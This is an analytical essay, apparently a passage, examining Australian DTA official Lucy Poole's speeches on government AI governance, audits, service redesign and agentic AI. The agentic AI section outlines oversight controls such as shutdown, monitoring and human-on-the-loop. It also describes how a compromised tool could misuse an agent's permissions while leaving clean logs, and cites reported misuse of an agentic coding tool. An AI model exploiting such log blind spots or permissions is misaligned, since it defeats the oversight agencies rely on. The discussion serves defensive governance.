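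Poole gave examples of real projects. Rangers on the Tiwi Islands use drones and AI to find abandoned fishing nets, with models trained on the rangers' annotations. The National Library of Australia has 58,000 hours of oral history recordings and can now transcribe an hour of audio in 90 seconds. These projects show that AI can be useful to government, but not that safeguards sped them up. The DTA had released its technical standard less than two weeks before the speech, and Poole's oldest example, an expert system for planning fires in Kakadu National Park, dates from 1986.

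Poole also reported on a DTA survey of accountable officials, covering 80 agencies. Most agencies were actively working with AI, whether by trialling tools, training staff or building it into their operations, but some had not started. Poole did not say how many, and IDM's *Government AI Survey Reveals Adoption Gaps* (2025), a trade press report on the speech, gives no further figures. Smaller agencies said they lacked skills and money, and worried about privacy and legal complexity. Poole added that old computer systems are hard to connect to AI and use up money that could pay for it. Better rules cannot fix most of these problems, though clear guidance might help with the legal ones.

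In an article that November on the APS AI Plan, Poole (2025) wrote that faster adoption and responsible use complement each other. She was more careful at the next Tech in Gov, on 4 August 2026, where she said governance should "make the safe path the easy path", with clear thresholds and simple ways to escalate a problem (Poole, 2026). She said that if governance is slow or disconnected from real work, staff will find ways around it, and some of those will create risks the agency cannot see.

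Poole has not offered direct evidence that governance speeds adoption, such as a comparison of similar agencies with stronger and weaker controls, or of the same agencies before and after a rule change. Her closest example is IP Australia, the patent and trademark agency, which she praised in August 2026 for learning through practical use over about eight years and accepting outside scrutiny.

The scrutiny was an audit by the Australian National Audit Office, which reports to parliament on how agencies perform. The auditors found IP Australia's use of AI in patent work "largely effective". But the agency had built and deployed all four of its AI tools before its current governance requirements existed, and applied those requirements to them afterwards. It told the auditors that it had started in lower-risk areas, which may be why this approach worked.

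Some evidence from the United States counts against Poole's argument. Nextgov's *Agency AI use doubled in 2024, GAO finds* (2025) reports that American agencies often told the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that complying with existing federal AI policies was a challenge. The rules evidently did not stop adoption, since use doubled in a year, but the increase does not show that they helped.

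In Australia, the dispute is mostly about the two AI roles in each agency. iTnews' *Federal chief AI officer roles set to go to existing APS staffers* (2025) argued that the new chief AI officers were "in direct conflict" with the accountable officials, who were meant to restrain adoption. In guidance seen by iTnews, the Department of Finance warned that acceleration without risk management is reckless and that the reverse leads to stagnation. The department preferred separate people for the two roles, and told agencies that combined them to be explicit about how they would manage "potential tensions".

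All but two of the 106 agencies required to appoint a chief AI officer had done so by 1 July 2026, according to Information Age's *Govt agencies that missed the chief AI officer deadline* (2026). IP Australia gave the chief AI officer role and the role responsible for AI risk to the same deputy head because it did not want to separate adoption from responsibility for risk. This fits Poole's view that the two belong together, but it also leaves no second official to object to the deputy head's decisions.

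Her argument is most convincing where one bad failure would make every agency more cautious. For a low-risk tool, another form mostly adds delay, which is presumably why the AI policy requires impact assessments only for uses that meet its criteria.

### Redesigning services

In her keynote of 22 April 2026, Poole (2026) said Australian public servants too often asked AI to help them do what they had always done, "only faster". She said agencies that are unsure where to start run a pilot or install a tool within their existing structures, and get small improvements. She wanted them to try things they could not do before, such as finding patterns across separate systems. The month before, she had been in London for Innovation 2026, a conference co-hosted by the British government, and came home asking why Australian public servants felt less able to be bold.

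She also gave an example of what can go wrong when an agency uses AI to help manage compliance cases. The model sorts incoming referrals, suggests a risk rating for each and recommends a next step based on past cases. But the case data sits in several systems with inconsistent definitions. For example (this detail is not Poole's), one system might count a warning letter as an earlier breach while another does not. Two businesses with the same history may then get different ratings, and staff may investigate only one of them.

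When the first business challenges the decision, the agency has to work out whether the data, the model or the risk rules caused it. That is hard if nobody is sure who approved the model, who can change the rules or who checks the results. A more accurate model would not solve this. Poole concluded that agencies should focus less on adopting AI quickly and more on integrating it well.

Old systems make integration harder. Poole cited a study by the consultancy Kearney that found organisations in heavily regulated sectors can spend 60–80% of their IT budgets just keeping such systems running. She acknowledged that estimates for Australia are still based largely on assumptions.

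Poole's strongest warning was about accessibility. Agencies can use AI to write alt text, the image description that a screen reader reads aloud to a blind user. She imagined a photograph of an official helping someone complete an application. AI might describe it as two people talking at a desk, which is accurate but leaves out why the picture is there. She concluded that accessibility "cannot be automated into existence", drawing on Alice Bennett's article for UNESCO's Ideas Lab about automated tools that create a false sense of inclusion.

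Poole thought the tools could help staff find problems, but she objected to using them in place of good design and contact with the people who depend on it. She said making a service accessible from the start was cheaper than fixing it later, but gave no figures. She also admired Estonia, which offers people services as their circumstances change so that they do not have to look for them. This is similar to the life events approach she promoted in 2019.

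Digital Watch's *AI adoption across Australian Public Service depends on trust, alignment and imagination* summarised the speech accurately but did not test its claims.

Poole returned to the subject of redesign that August. She said automation makes an existing process faster, while improvement means asking whether the process should stay the same. She suggested using process mining, which analyses where work waits or loops back, before applying specialist AI. One of her examples was Cropify, an Australian company whose system classifies lentil samples in about 90 seconds, compared with 24 minutes by hand. The gain is large but mainly in speed, so the example does not illustrate her distinction very well.

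### Accountability and the Taxation Office audit

On 17 July 2026 Poole spoke to the chairs of agencies' audit and risk committees, which scrutinise how management controls its risks. Poole (2026) told them that accountability cannot be outsourced. An agency that buys AI from a supplier remains responsible for how it uses the system.

She wanted the committees to ask for evidence rather than rely on polished papers. A single check before launch is not enough, because systems and their uses change. Management should know which tools staff are using now, including "shadow AI", the consumer tools that staff turn to when official ones are slow or unavailable. It should also know who owns the risk and whether a system's behaviour has drifted. In the slides for the talk, *Keeping Trust In the Loop*, Poole (2026) suggested asking whether staff feel supported to report shadow AI or encouraged to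 hide it.

Poole also urged the committees to get involved earlier, saying that a committee that turns up only at the end is "practising absence", not independence. However, a committee that has helped to shape a project may find it harder to criticise later. Poole said that committees should not become cheerleaders, but did not explain how they could avoid this.

Her main evidence was an audit of AI governance at the Australian Taxation Office, the federal tax agency, published in February 2025. Poole correctly reported that the office's arrangements were only partly effective and that it had agreed to all seven recommendations. She said this was not a story about an agency "doing AI badly", and that the office was in many ways ahead of most others because its arrangements were mature enough to audit. For her, the lesson was the gap between having a framework and having evidence that it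 works.

The Australian National Audit Office was more critical. It chose to audit the tax office because of its extensive use of technology, not because its AI governance was mature. The auditors concluded that the tax office "lacks effective arrangements" for designing, developing, deploying and monitoring its AI models. They examined 14 models deployed between July 2023 and May 2024 and found no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring.

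The tax office had a data ethics framework, but 74% of its models in production had no completed ethics assessment in August 2024, which fits Poole's lesson well. In other areas, though, such as designing or developing models, the office had no framework of policies and procedures to gather evidence about.

Poole may still be right that the tax office was ahead of most agencies. In 2023–24, only 64% of federal bodies that used AI had internal policies on it, and 27% had policies on assurance. The tax office had a policy on public generative AI tools from December 2023. The auditors did not rank agencies, so the comparison was Poole's own judgement.

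The audit also fits poorly with a speech about outsourcing, because the tax office mainly used models it had built itself, 43 of which were in production in May 2024. Its problems show that an agency can lose track of AI even when it builds the models itself. The auditors found that the office lacked enough central oversight of its AI use, which supports Poole's advice about keeping a live view of it.

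### Paying for AI after the pilot

In her August 2026 speech, Poole discussed what happens when a trial succeeds. "A pilot proves that something can work," she said. "Scale proves that we can operate it." A working pilot may have clean data and a few enthusiastic users. A full service must handle old systems, imperfect data, procurement rules and far more cases. The agency must also be able to explain what happened when the system makes a mistake.

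Poole said that before an agency widely uses even a seemingly simple AI tool, such as one that sorts incoming letters, it has to limit what the tool can access, write clear rules for classifying letters and passing on difficult ones, keep records, and make sure staff know when to step in. If a pilot shows that the agency's data or processes are not ready, the agency has learned something useful and should not count the pilot as a failure.

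Poole told the audit committees in July that agencies often cost AI properly only once, at the pilot stage. The business case may cover the licence, integration and initial training, but leave out monitoring, maintenance and eventual retirement. In August she added that chief information officers face rising bills for old systems as well as for cloud and AI services. Cloud and AI suppliers often charge by use, so total spending can rise even as the price of each request falls. Poole wanted agencies to monitor usage in real time and compare the cost with results, not with the number of users or prompts.

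The two audits suggest that this advice is needed. The tax office had no way to measure whether its automation and AI strategy was effective. At IP Australia, which Poole used in her speech as an example of a good learning culture, the auditors found qualitative evidence of better quality and efficiency but few figures, and rated monitoring and reporting "partly effective". The agency therefore falls short of the standard she set in the same speech.

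She also asked suppliers for more help. Software updates that used to arrive over weeks can now take effect within hours, which leaves agencies little time to check them. Poole said agencies still needed testing, notice of important changes, and the ability to reverse an update or pause a system. She did not say what an agency should do if a supplier refuses.

### Agentic AI

Agentic AI systems take actions across tools and workflows rather than only producing text or advice. In April 2026 Poole said agentic AI was "on the horizon" and that the real question was when it would arrive. She cited a Deloitte finding that about a quarter of organisations had already piloted such systems. The DTA had also seen AI agents using its websites and policies. She said the agency was planning an agentic AI addendum to its technical standard.

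The addendum appeared about six weeks later, on 4 June. In the Digital Transformation Agency's announcement (2026), Poole said agents could gather data for a compliance review or collect the information staff need to approve an application. In both cases, people would still use the results. She hoped to reduce friction in services "to near zero" while keeping safeguards.

The Digital Transformation Agency's guidance covers an AI agent's whole life cycle. Agencies should build decision points and approvals into the workflow so that one error does not cause a chain of others. They should limit what the agent remembers, test it against hostile scenarios and monitor it for unexpected behaviour. They also need a way to shut it down quickly and return to a safe state. One example of oversight in the guidance is a "human-on-the-loop" model, in which the agent works by itself while a person watches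 and intervenes when necessary.

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *Whole of AI lifecycle* says agencies "must" assign human accountability for decisions that result from AI agents. The DTA's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* says agencies exploring, developing or using agentic AI are expected to apply it alongside the technical standard. But the standard is voluntary, so the "must" has little force for an agency that does not follow it.

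In July, Poole made delegated authority central to her argument about agentic AI. She told the audit committee chairs to ask management what a system may do, how the agency limits that authority, and whether anyone could later reconstruct what happened. She had raised the issue in April, when she asked who or what would be authorised to act, and on whose behalf.

Poole's example was a procurement agent with access to contracts, supplier information and payments. Even if the agent stays within its permissions, someone who compromises a tool connected to it may be able to misuse those permissions. She also cited a late 2025 case, disclosed by the AI company Anthropic, in which a state-sponsored group misused one of the company's agentic coding tools to target about thirty organisations.

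Poole concluded that a clean log does not prove that nothing went wrong, because it may show only a trusted agent doing what it was allowed to do. This is a problem for the addendum, which relies partly on auditable logs. Her answer was to treat access, identity and permissions as matters for an agency's leaders, not technical details. Agencies would then have to set tight limits before an agent starts work, because they may not be able to spot misuse afterwards.

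### What the speeches leave out

In these speeches Poole does not discuss whether people could lose control of very advanced AI, or whether the government should regulate the companies that build it. This does not show what she thinks, because neither subject is part of the DTA's job. The AI Safety Institute is responsible for testing advanced AI. ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making, discusses the institute in an article on the technology's risks. The industry department published the government's response to a Senate inquiry on wider AI policy (Australian Government, 2026).

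Poole has said little about whether public servants will lose their jobs to AI. Her November 2025 article quoted Katy Gallagher, the finance minister, who said the government did not see widespread adoption "as a way of replacing people". In August 2026 Poole said that many pilots test whether a machine can do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and that a better question is whether AI helps people find evidence and use their judgement.
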